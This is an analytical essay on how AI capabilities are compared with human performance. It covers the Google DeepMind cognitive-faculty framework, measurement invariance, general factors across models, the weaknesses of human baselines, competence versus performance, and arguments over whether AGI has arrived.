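The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 avoids the problem by not computing a total. It draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience than CHC theory does, and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

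The protocol has three stages. First, researchers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and they should be secret so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large, broad sample of educated adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, the researchers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and the ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

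Percentiles are easier to interpret than a grader's points out of ten, but they can mislead when read together. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. If people's scores on the faculties follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, close to the usual figure for mental tests, only about one person in eleven is below the median on all ten. On at least one faculty, everyone else would beat a system that scored exactly at the median on all of them. Only about one person in eleven would match or beat that system on everything. Ten median scores therefore don't describe a typical person, who is better at some things than at others.

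The framework is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate for putting the framework into practice, partly because many are public. They announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five abilities where the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The framework also leaves some things out on purpose. Speed isn't one of the faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is not very useful. The framework also excludes propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks. Creativity has no category of its own because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Even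 a system with a good profile still needs to be tested on the actual work someone wants it to do.

Tools can also prevent a test from measuring the intended ability. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in software, since that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. The protocol requires giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory if both sides look up the answers.

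### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A deeper objection to all of these schemes is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all healthy adults share equally, because an ability that doesn't vary can't produce correlations. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard, so IQ tests for adults don't ask about it. A machine might lack this sort of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some of it, such as by asking whether the events in a short video are physically possible, but CHC theory doesn't guarantee that their list is complete.

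Conversely, a task that reveals a lot about people can reveal little about a machine. Arithmetic is among the best single indicators of *g* in people, since those who are good at it tend to do well on other mental tests, but a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic doesn't indicate any other ability.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human psychological tests to AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its scores have a known meaning only within that population, which doesn't include language models.

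The property that would allow us to carry a test over to a new group is called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues start from a simple model of how someone answers question i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the person's score on the question, and ξ is their true level of the trait. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, αᵢ is a baseline that makes some questions easier than others, and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant across groups if F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of scores and g here is the group. This means that once we know someone's true level, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

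A mathematics test written in difficult English breaks this rule. Two students with equal mathematical ability will get different scores if only one is fluent, because the test partly measures the other student's English. Researchers check for such problems by estimating the loadings and baselines separately in each group and comparing them. If they differ, either the test is flawed or the trait isn't the same in both groups.

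Language models fail the check on personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. In a larger study described in *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires often ask about a trait in both directions, for example with "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. The two kinds of item correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 in human samples but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so a model that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the question says, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation among models, compared with 9 to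 16% among people.

This doesn't prove that ability tests fail in the same way, since a model can't solve a mathematics problem just by tending to agree. But we can still doubt whether a right answer implies the same thing about a model as it does about a person. Language models have done well on the American bar exam, and Sühr and colleagues worry that such results lead people to trust the models too much. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. People who know enough law to pass the exam hardly ever invent precedents, so an exam for people doesn't have to test for this.

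*A Definition of AGI* tests whether models invent facts. Avoiding this is worth 4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval, and both models tested got none of them. Designers of a test battery based on human abilities can therefore add items for failures that are rare in people, provided they know what those failures are. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that most real tasks, and many of their own tests, draw on several abilities at once. This weakens any claim that a test isolates one ability, even in people.

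Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, require human-level results but not human-like processes, so a machine may pass a memory test without having anything like human memory. They do list construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, among the sources of uncertainty in a profile. They also say that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance.

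The evidence a test score needs depends on what we want to conclude from it. A fair comparison on a certain kind of logic puzzle is enough to show that a model solves those puzzles better than 80% of adults. To conclude that it therefore reasons better than 80% of adults, including on problems nobody has tried, we also need evidence that success on the puzzles goes along with success elsewhere. Psychologists have gathered that evidence for people over decades, but for machines it has to come from testing machines, and one model's results may not hold for the next.

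Sühr and colleagues would prefer tests designed for AI from the start. They accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably, at least when the models were trained on the same data. They also admit that the right population for calibrating a new test is unclear. A public leaderboard may list thousands of models, but many are minor variations on a few originals, and researchers disagree on whether to treat a model as one individual or as a whole population of possible speakers.

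### Looking for a general factor in AI

Researchers can test whether the factors found in human intelligence also apply to machines by repeating the factor analysis with AI models in place of people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that this had only just become feasible because too few models had previously been capable of complex behavior.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after discarding near-duplicates. Their 12 tests came mostly from a large multiple-choice exam. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, well above the average in humans. Later work also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise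 and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 that had results on all five benchmarks he chose.

| Study | Subjects | Tests | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human studies | People | Varied | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

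A general factor is a property of a population, not of any one of its members, so this doesn't mean that AI models are more "generally intelligent" than people. Studies have found a general factor in dogs and in orangutans. It shows that those who are better at one thing tend to be better at others, but it doesn't measure how good any of them are. If every model solved every problem, scores wouldn't vary and there would be no general factor.

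The strength of the factor also has several ordinary explanations. Models don't get tired, and many of their tests have hundreds of questions, so their scores contain less noise than human ones. The tests are also similar. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or speed, and the *Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes from its own figure of 75% that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. But similarity doesn't fully explain the factor's strength, since even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test, which are also similar to each other, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

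Scores on any two benchmarks also rise together because old models are bad at most things and new models are good at most things. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of the largest factor fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the factor remained.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. Larger models do better on almost everything, and nothing comparable is true of people. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences separate capabilities, which in turn influence the benchmark scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this statistical model, which fitted the data better than ordinary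 factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. Size can't be the only cause, though, because it explained only about a quarter of the variation in general ability in Ilić and Gignac's sample. They point out that the amount and quality of training data should also matter.

It is also unclear whether machines have the broad abilities described by CHC theory. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to measure four of these abilities: fluid reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The four-factor model produced impossible results, including negative variances. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group of tests, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. This is the most direct evidence that a classification of human abilities may not fit AI. However, knowledge and reading are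 hard to separate in people too, and Ilić and Gignac admit that their measures of fluid reasoning were only acceptable.

Krakauer reports signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the second figure comes from four models, too few for a firm conclusion. He also found that after he removed the general factor, most of the benchmarks correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, which he interprets as a sign of hidden specialization. But removing a factor on which five tests load almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 in almost any data. The positive correlations that remained, between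 competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between simpler arithmetic and writing code, might be informative.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence". Intelligence tests are supposed to contain problems new to the test taker, but a model trained on much of the internet may have encountered something similar to most of the questions. Its scores could then reflect achievement, as final exam scores do, more than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Factor analysis can't distinguish the two, because students who had studied the same textbook, some harder than others, would also produce a strong general factor.

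## Which people, and under what conditions?

We can't check a claim that a program is "human-level" at some task without knowing which people the program matched, what tools they had, how much time and pay they got, and how many attempts each side had.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, shows how much these details matter. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program could name five categories for each picture and got credit if any was right. AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, scored 84.7%. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, had five untrained people try the same task for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The best human score the group could find came from an annotator who had learned many of the categories by practicing on a few hundred pictures.

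| People | Their score | AlexNet's 84.7% is |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 81% | Better |
| Best of the five | 89% | Worse |
| Practiced annotator | 94.9% | Worse |

The other conditions could have changed the result too. AlexNet beat the median untrained person by less than four points, and a sheet of labeled example pictures might have closed that gap. AI Impacts set no time limit, so people stopped when they ran out of patience. Paying them for each right answer would probably have raised their scores, and limiting them to one second per picture would have lowered them. The number of guesses also matters. Someone who recognizes a terrier but doesn't know which breed can name five breeds, and would be right a fifth as often with only one guess.

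"Expert" is also vague. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, which collects published human scores, lists two results for people with doctoral-level training in the relevant subject, 69.7% and 81.2%. A program that scores 75% is therefore either above or below expert level. It is far above PhD holders and students from other fields, who got 21.9%, less than they would have got by guessing. (The test's makers had deliberately kept questions that most non-experts got wrong.)

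Even within their own field, experts don't know everything. The Lab's August 2026 follow-up, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, reports that the experts scored 43.3% on one chemistry test, while the best model scored 80.9%. The Lab thinks this gap reflects how widely models can recall facts more than their ability to do science.

Groups do better than individuals. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, online workers average 77%, but a human panel gets 98% because a puzzle counts as solved if at least two members could solve it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The teams solved a combined 35% of the problems, so each team may have scored lower.

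Machines can also benefit from pooled attempts. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system may give very different results when it repeats the same task. Suppose a program has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each independent try. If one success in five tries is enough, it scores 92%. If it has to succeed all five times, it scores 1%. A person who solves 70% of the problems does worse than this program under the first rule and much better under the second. The first rule makes sense when a computer can easily check the answers, but not when a user has to act on the program's first answer.

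*The Relativity of AGI* concludes from such difficulties that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or a budget of resources for the comparison. This is a good objection to using the phrase by itself, but it doesn't rule out a specific claim like "scores higher than 90% of American accountants on this exam, in three hours, with a calculator".

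The date when AI reaches "human level" can shift by years depending on which people it is compared with. On technical and scientific tests, the Policy Lab estimates that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. Extending the trend, the Lab expects models to reach the level of the top human performers around October 2027.

### Ten medians

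Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least a high-school education as their comparison group. They wanted to cover a wide range of people while including abilities that usually develop in adulthood and through formal education.

Leaving out people with less schooling raises the standard somewhat, but it is still low on specialized subjects. The framework counts legal and medical knowledge as parts of memory, and most adults have studied neither law nor medicine. A system could know more law than the median person in the sample and still be useless to a law firm.

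Few people would reach the human median on all ten of the framework's faculties. Yet Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.

If the ten faculties were independent, so that ability in one did not predict ability in the others, a person chosen at random would have a one-in-two chance of beating the median on each faculty. The chance of beating it on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

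Human abilities do go together, which makes all-round success more common. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the share rises to the 1 in 11 mentioned earlier. The reason is surprisingly simple. We can treat each score as the sum of two equally important parts, a general part that a person brings to all ten faculties and a specific part for that faculty alone:

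score on faculty i = G + Sᵢ

The median score is 0, so a person beats the median on faculty i when Sᵢ is greater than −G. They beat it on all ten faculties when −G is smaller than every one of the ten S's. Since −G and the ten S's are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of beating the median on all ten is 1 in 11.

So about 91% of people would fail a test meant to represent human level. Under the same assumptions, for half of all people to pass, we would have to lower the mark on each faculty from the 50th percentile to about the 14th.

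People who are below the median in a cognitive faculty mostly manage, because they choose work that suits them and leave the rest to others. A company that wants one AI system to do every kind of job can't rely on that, so median performance in all ten faculties may be a sensible engineering target.

Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which they say can match almost anyone in the sample. This claim is much better supported, because only 1% of people can beat such a system on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten, regardless of how the faculties correlate.

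### How researchers measure the human side

Researchers have often been careless in how they test the people they choose. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tests. The best programs had beaten the human score on six of them, which led some people to call the programs' abilities superhuman.

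The programs answered every question, but the people usually answered only a sample. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, or 3% of the test. A sample that small has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is more than the best program's lead of 3.4 points.

Pay ranged from $23.75 an hour on some of the tests to $3.60 an hour on one where Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the programs' lead over people. On another test, people got 18% of the questions wrong even though each had only two possible answers, and the researchers didn't report the pay.

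Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key said that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. An error like this lowers a careful reader's score and may raise the score of a program that has picked up accidental patterns in the training questions.

Questions without a clear answer favor machines for a similar reason. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) cites a finding that 20% of the examples in several datasets about logical implication were significantly ambiguous. Suppose 60% of people read a sentence one way and 40% the other, and the answer key follows the majority. People who report their own reading will score 60% on such questions. A program that has learned to predict the majority will score 100%, without understanding the sentences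 any better.

Declerck and colleagues also point out that IBM tested Deep Blue against Kasparov and its quiz program Watson against two *Jeopardy!* champions, whereas language researchers often settled for a vaguely estimated "human baseline". A program can count as superhuman by that baseline while performing far below the best people.

Studies newer than SuperGLUE tend to describe their participants more fully, but their samples are often still small. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. The PhD students were 23 years old on average, so their results say little about experienced researchers. *RAIL* (2026), a test of hearing and understanding sound, had 24 participants, and between two and five of them answered each question. Samples this small may be enough to estimate a rough average, but not to locate the 90th or 99th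 percentile, since the top 1% of 24 people is less than one person.

A newer problem is that some participants in human baseline studies may be using AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) mentions earlier estimates that 5% to 35% of online survey respondents do. If 20% of the participants in a baseline study secretly submitted answers from a model that scores 90%, and the rest scored 60% on their own, the study would report a human score of 66%.

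Better reporting would help readers spot these weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, cited by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons with AI.

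The Policy Lab's work shows how gaps in the data can distort a comparison. Most of its human groups had only two to four scores each. Researchers mainly give average people common-sense questions, which were long hard for AI, and give experts difficult science questions. When the Lab put all the tests on a single scale of difficulty for AI, the average human came out above the experts. The Lab removed eight of the 38 tests from its main analysis to fix this. In the follow-up, it built into its statistical model the assumption that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. That is reasonable for most tests, but it means the ranking of the human groups is partly assumed rather than found.

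### When a low score doesn't show a lack of ability

Even an accurate score can mislead us about what a person or machine is capable of. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip.

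Psychologists have found that babies stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone recommends testing machines with the same care. One study found images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition networks confidently labeled "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". These labels are less bizarre than they seem, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list and couldn't answer "gray stripes on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such lists, people chose the machines' labels more often than chance would predict.

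Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways we can underrate machines by treating people as the standard. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a machine's failure always shows a lack of competence when something else may have caused it.

One example concerns grammar. In a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not with the nouns in between. An earlier study found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did, but it had given the people instructions, practice and feedback without giving the models any of these. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better.

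Too little computing time, like too little instruction, can make a test understate ability. Researchers can set how many times one experimental model repeats its internal processing before it answers. When the question was whether someone needed larger jars because the jars or the glow sticks were too big, the model's top choice was "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. On a test that allowed only a few repetitions, the same model would have got the question wrong.

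The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, or dismissing a machine's competence because it works differently from us. Suppose a neural network learns a general method of addition that no person uses, and gets the right answer for numbers it has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it can add. Anyone who denies this is requiring human-like processes, when the question was about human-level results.

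We can also give machines too much credit. A program that has memorized a huge table of sums can't add in this sense, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a real system that classified photographs of skin cancer successfully but relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. This is a problem because the ruler has nothing to do with the growth itself, not because doctors work differently. The method will fail in a clinic that includes a ruler in every photograph or in none.

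For both humans and machines, the test is whether the method still works on new cases. We can overestimate human ability too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often score machines against an exaggerated idea of human competence and rarely examine human performance as skeptically as machine performance.

The distinction can be misused to excuse any failure. For example, language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf side with the defenders, but people also have to keep track of positions to solve these puzzles, and they can do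 it.

Firestone's approach offers a way to settle such cases, which is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, to use sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their silence was. Firestone's machine example is a study that trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two shapes were the same. All nine did no better, or barely better, than guessing. The labels were the same for people and machines, and sharper human eyesight couldn't explain the difference, so Firestone concluded that the networks really did lack something. (This was a finding about the networks of that time, not about machines in general.)

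Whether competence or performance matters more depends on what we want to know. An employer needs a system that does the job, and gains little from knowing that it would have succeeded under ideal conditions. Hidden competence matters to a forecaster because a better prompt, a calculator or more computing time can turn a failure into a success without any new discovery.

### How wide is the human range?

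If people differ only slightly on the scale of possible minds, it hardly matters which of them we choose as the benchmark. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues for roughly this view in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He contrasts the everyday scale of intelligence, which seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, with a longer one on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used a similar picture.

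The argument for a narrow range of human intelligence is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or with other possible minds. If so, getting an AI from the level of a dull person to that of a genius might take little engineering work. AI would spend decades below the human range and then pass through it so fast that we would barely notice.

The history of AI in particular tasks mostly looks different. AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human players. It covered chess in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and draughts and StarCraft in two other 2020 studies.

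| Task | Period | Years to cross the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | | Over 30 |
| Go | Before 1987–2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft (to high professional level) | | About 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Its upper end comes from one practiced annotator, who made errors on 5.1% of 1,500 pictures. The program said to have surpassed this person in 2015 had an error rate of 4.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Programs might have taken longer to surpass a group of well-trained people.

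Chess programs improved about as fast above the human range as within it. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or roughly 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, a gain of 47 points a year. The early ratings are unreliable, however. Chess programs also don't write better chess programs, so their progress doesn't show what would happen with an AI that could improve AI.

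These cases don't refute Yudkowsky, because a chess beginner and a champion differ mainly in how much they have practiced. His claim is about how far people differ in general intelligence, which is harder to measure than chess skill. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at board games, partly because training may matter less.

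It also offers evidence that performance varies a lot even among trained people. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But some of this variation may come from learning or motivation rather than intelligence.

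Harmful mutations weaken the argument from similar brains. New ones appear in every generation, and some probably make people's brains work a little less well, so people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part can make a car slower, but this doesn't show that it is easy to make a car faster. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a dead person's brain, which is often built much like a living person's, although nobody thinks that an AI as capable as a dead person is nearly as capable as a living one. It concludes that we can learn very little from differences between people about how fast AI will improve.

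Measuring the range in years is also unreliable, because the number of years depends on how much money, computing power and talent people devote to the task. Few people worked on Go programs in the 1980s. The Policy Lab estimates that on technical tests, models took only about three years to go from the level of average people to that of experts, far less than in chess or Go, but companies were spending heavily on AI during that time. The range could be narrow for such tests, or the effort could have been enormous.

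Either way, three years is long enough for the choice of people to matter. Someone who expects AI to transform research when it reaches "human level" should mean the level of the people who do that research, who differ greatly from the median adult with a high-school diploma.

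## Uneven abilities and the claim that human level has been reached

Even after we choose the right people to compare a machine with, there may be no single date when it reaches their level, because different tasks are hard for machines and for people.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or solve intelligence-test problems as well as an adult, but very hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

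Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it so well that seeing feels effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. It feels hard because we do it slowly and make many mistakes. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

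This explanation works well for walking and arithmetic but less well for language, which is also young by evolutionary standards. Computers handled language badly for decades and improved greatly once they could learn from enormous amounts of text, so the supply of examples seems to matter too. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, describes asking language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew a decent possum but placed the labels more or less at random. The commenter thinks this happened because hardly anyone writes down how to find an animal's ear, which every child already knows.

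Another commenter there suspects that part of the weakness comes from how AI companies build these models and has little to do with evolution. Companies have often built the visual part of a model separately and attached it to the language part afterward. Programs designed only to find objects in pictures are already better than language models at spotting every cat in a photograph.

A machine whose strengths differ from ours will surpass us at different times on different tasks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no program did well in the five-minute Turing test until 2025.

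Suppose people score 100 on each of ten tasks. An AI starts at 100 on the first task, 90 on the second, and so on down to 10 on the last, and each of its scores rises by 10 points a year. It matches people on the first task at the start, its average score reaches 100 after four and a half years, and it matches people on the last task after nine. Forecasters could use any of these dates for "human-level AI". After nine years, the AI scores 190 on the first task and 145 on average, so a system that has only just matched people on every task is far better than people on most of them.

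### The Riemann hypothesis and Humanity's First Exam

Two results from November 2026 show how uneven the best models are. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that the proof was valid and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

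Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, they started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. That proof uses a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the tool with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how long the series had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

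A mathematician and an AI therefore share the achievement. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the result doesn't show that the public version of Claude could solve the problem if simply asked. But nobody had solved it in 167 years, with or without help, and near the end Claude was well ahead of a professional mathematician working on the same problem. For those steps at least, Claude was above the level of a strong human expert.

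Four days later, Google DeepMind published a test of much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions about text and images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four closely related variants, so the researchers can measure both whether a model can succeed and how consistently it does.

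| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| One right answer on one try | 96–98% |
| At least one right answer in four tries, on every question in a family | 100% |
| Right answers on all four tries, on every question in a family | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The strictest rule requires 16 right answers per family. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would pass only 61% of the families. The best models do much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families.

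Many of those few involve images. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason reduced these mistakes much less than it reduced mistakes on text. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects accounted for 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). However, 58% of the questions include images, so visual errors would have been common even if models were equally good with images and text.

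The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also lowers the scores. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The test therefore shows that surprising failures exist, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

The 86% score is also not as clearly below human level as it looks. Most people can answer these questions, but they don't necessarily get them right every time. Someone who made a random mistake on one answer in a hundred would pass about 85% of the families, almost the same as the best models. To compare the two fairly, we would need to test people on all 16 answers under the same rule.

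*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is stronger evidence of a gap. It has 85 visual problems of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people scored between 94% and 98%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. A gap of 85 points is too large to be explained by who took part, even though three people would normally be far too few for a baseline. The models date from before September 2026, so newer ones may do better.

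A model can thus get nearly everything right on one set of questions that people find easy and nearly everything wrong on another. *HumanSightBench* (2026) makes it less likely that these gaps appear only because researchers look for questions that models fail. It argues that such a test should establish, separately from model performance, that people can solve its problems. It still found consistent weaknesses in models across 2,876 questions.

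### The argument that AGI has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI has reached human level, though its uneven abilities may make the claim seem premature. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already said the same of the models of 2023. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose, though far worse than later computers.

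Chen and his colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But we can recognize clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

They then ask how we know that other people are intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes much of the article, their answer is that we infer it from how people talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. For example, a doctor who sees a rash and a fever infers measles because it would explain both better than anything else. Chen and colleagues think that we should judge machines the same way, and that no single test is decisive.

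Erika Johnson's description of the article for the University of California lists three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, along with competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that models had reached the first two tiers, and that we don't ask ordinary people to reach the third. The Riemann proof came nine months later and arguably belongs in the third tier, although a mathematician helped.

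Chen and colleagues argue largely by rejecting requirements for general intelligence. In their view, it doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes, or universal mastery, because nobody can do every cognitive task. A machine also needn't resemble a human brain or be superintelligent. They think critics who demand these things are asking more of machines than of people.

This is a fair complaint about many critics, and it easily answers objections based on Humanity's First Exam, since a person who miscounted some coffee mugs would still be intelligent. But scoring 10% where people score 96% is more than an imperfection. A defender could reply that a blind person would also fail the visual test, and nobody doubts that blind people have general intelligence. That seems right to me about intelligence, but the gap would still matter to an employer who needs someone to read diagrams.

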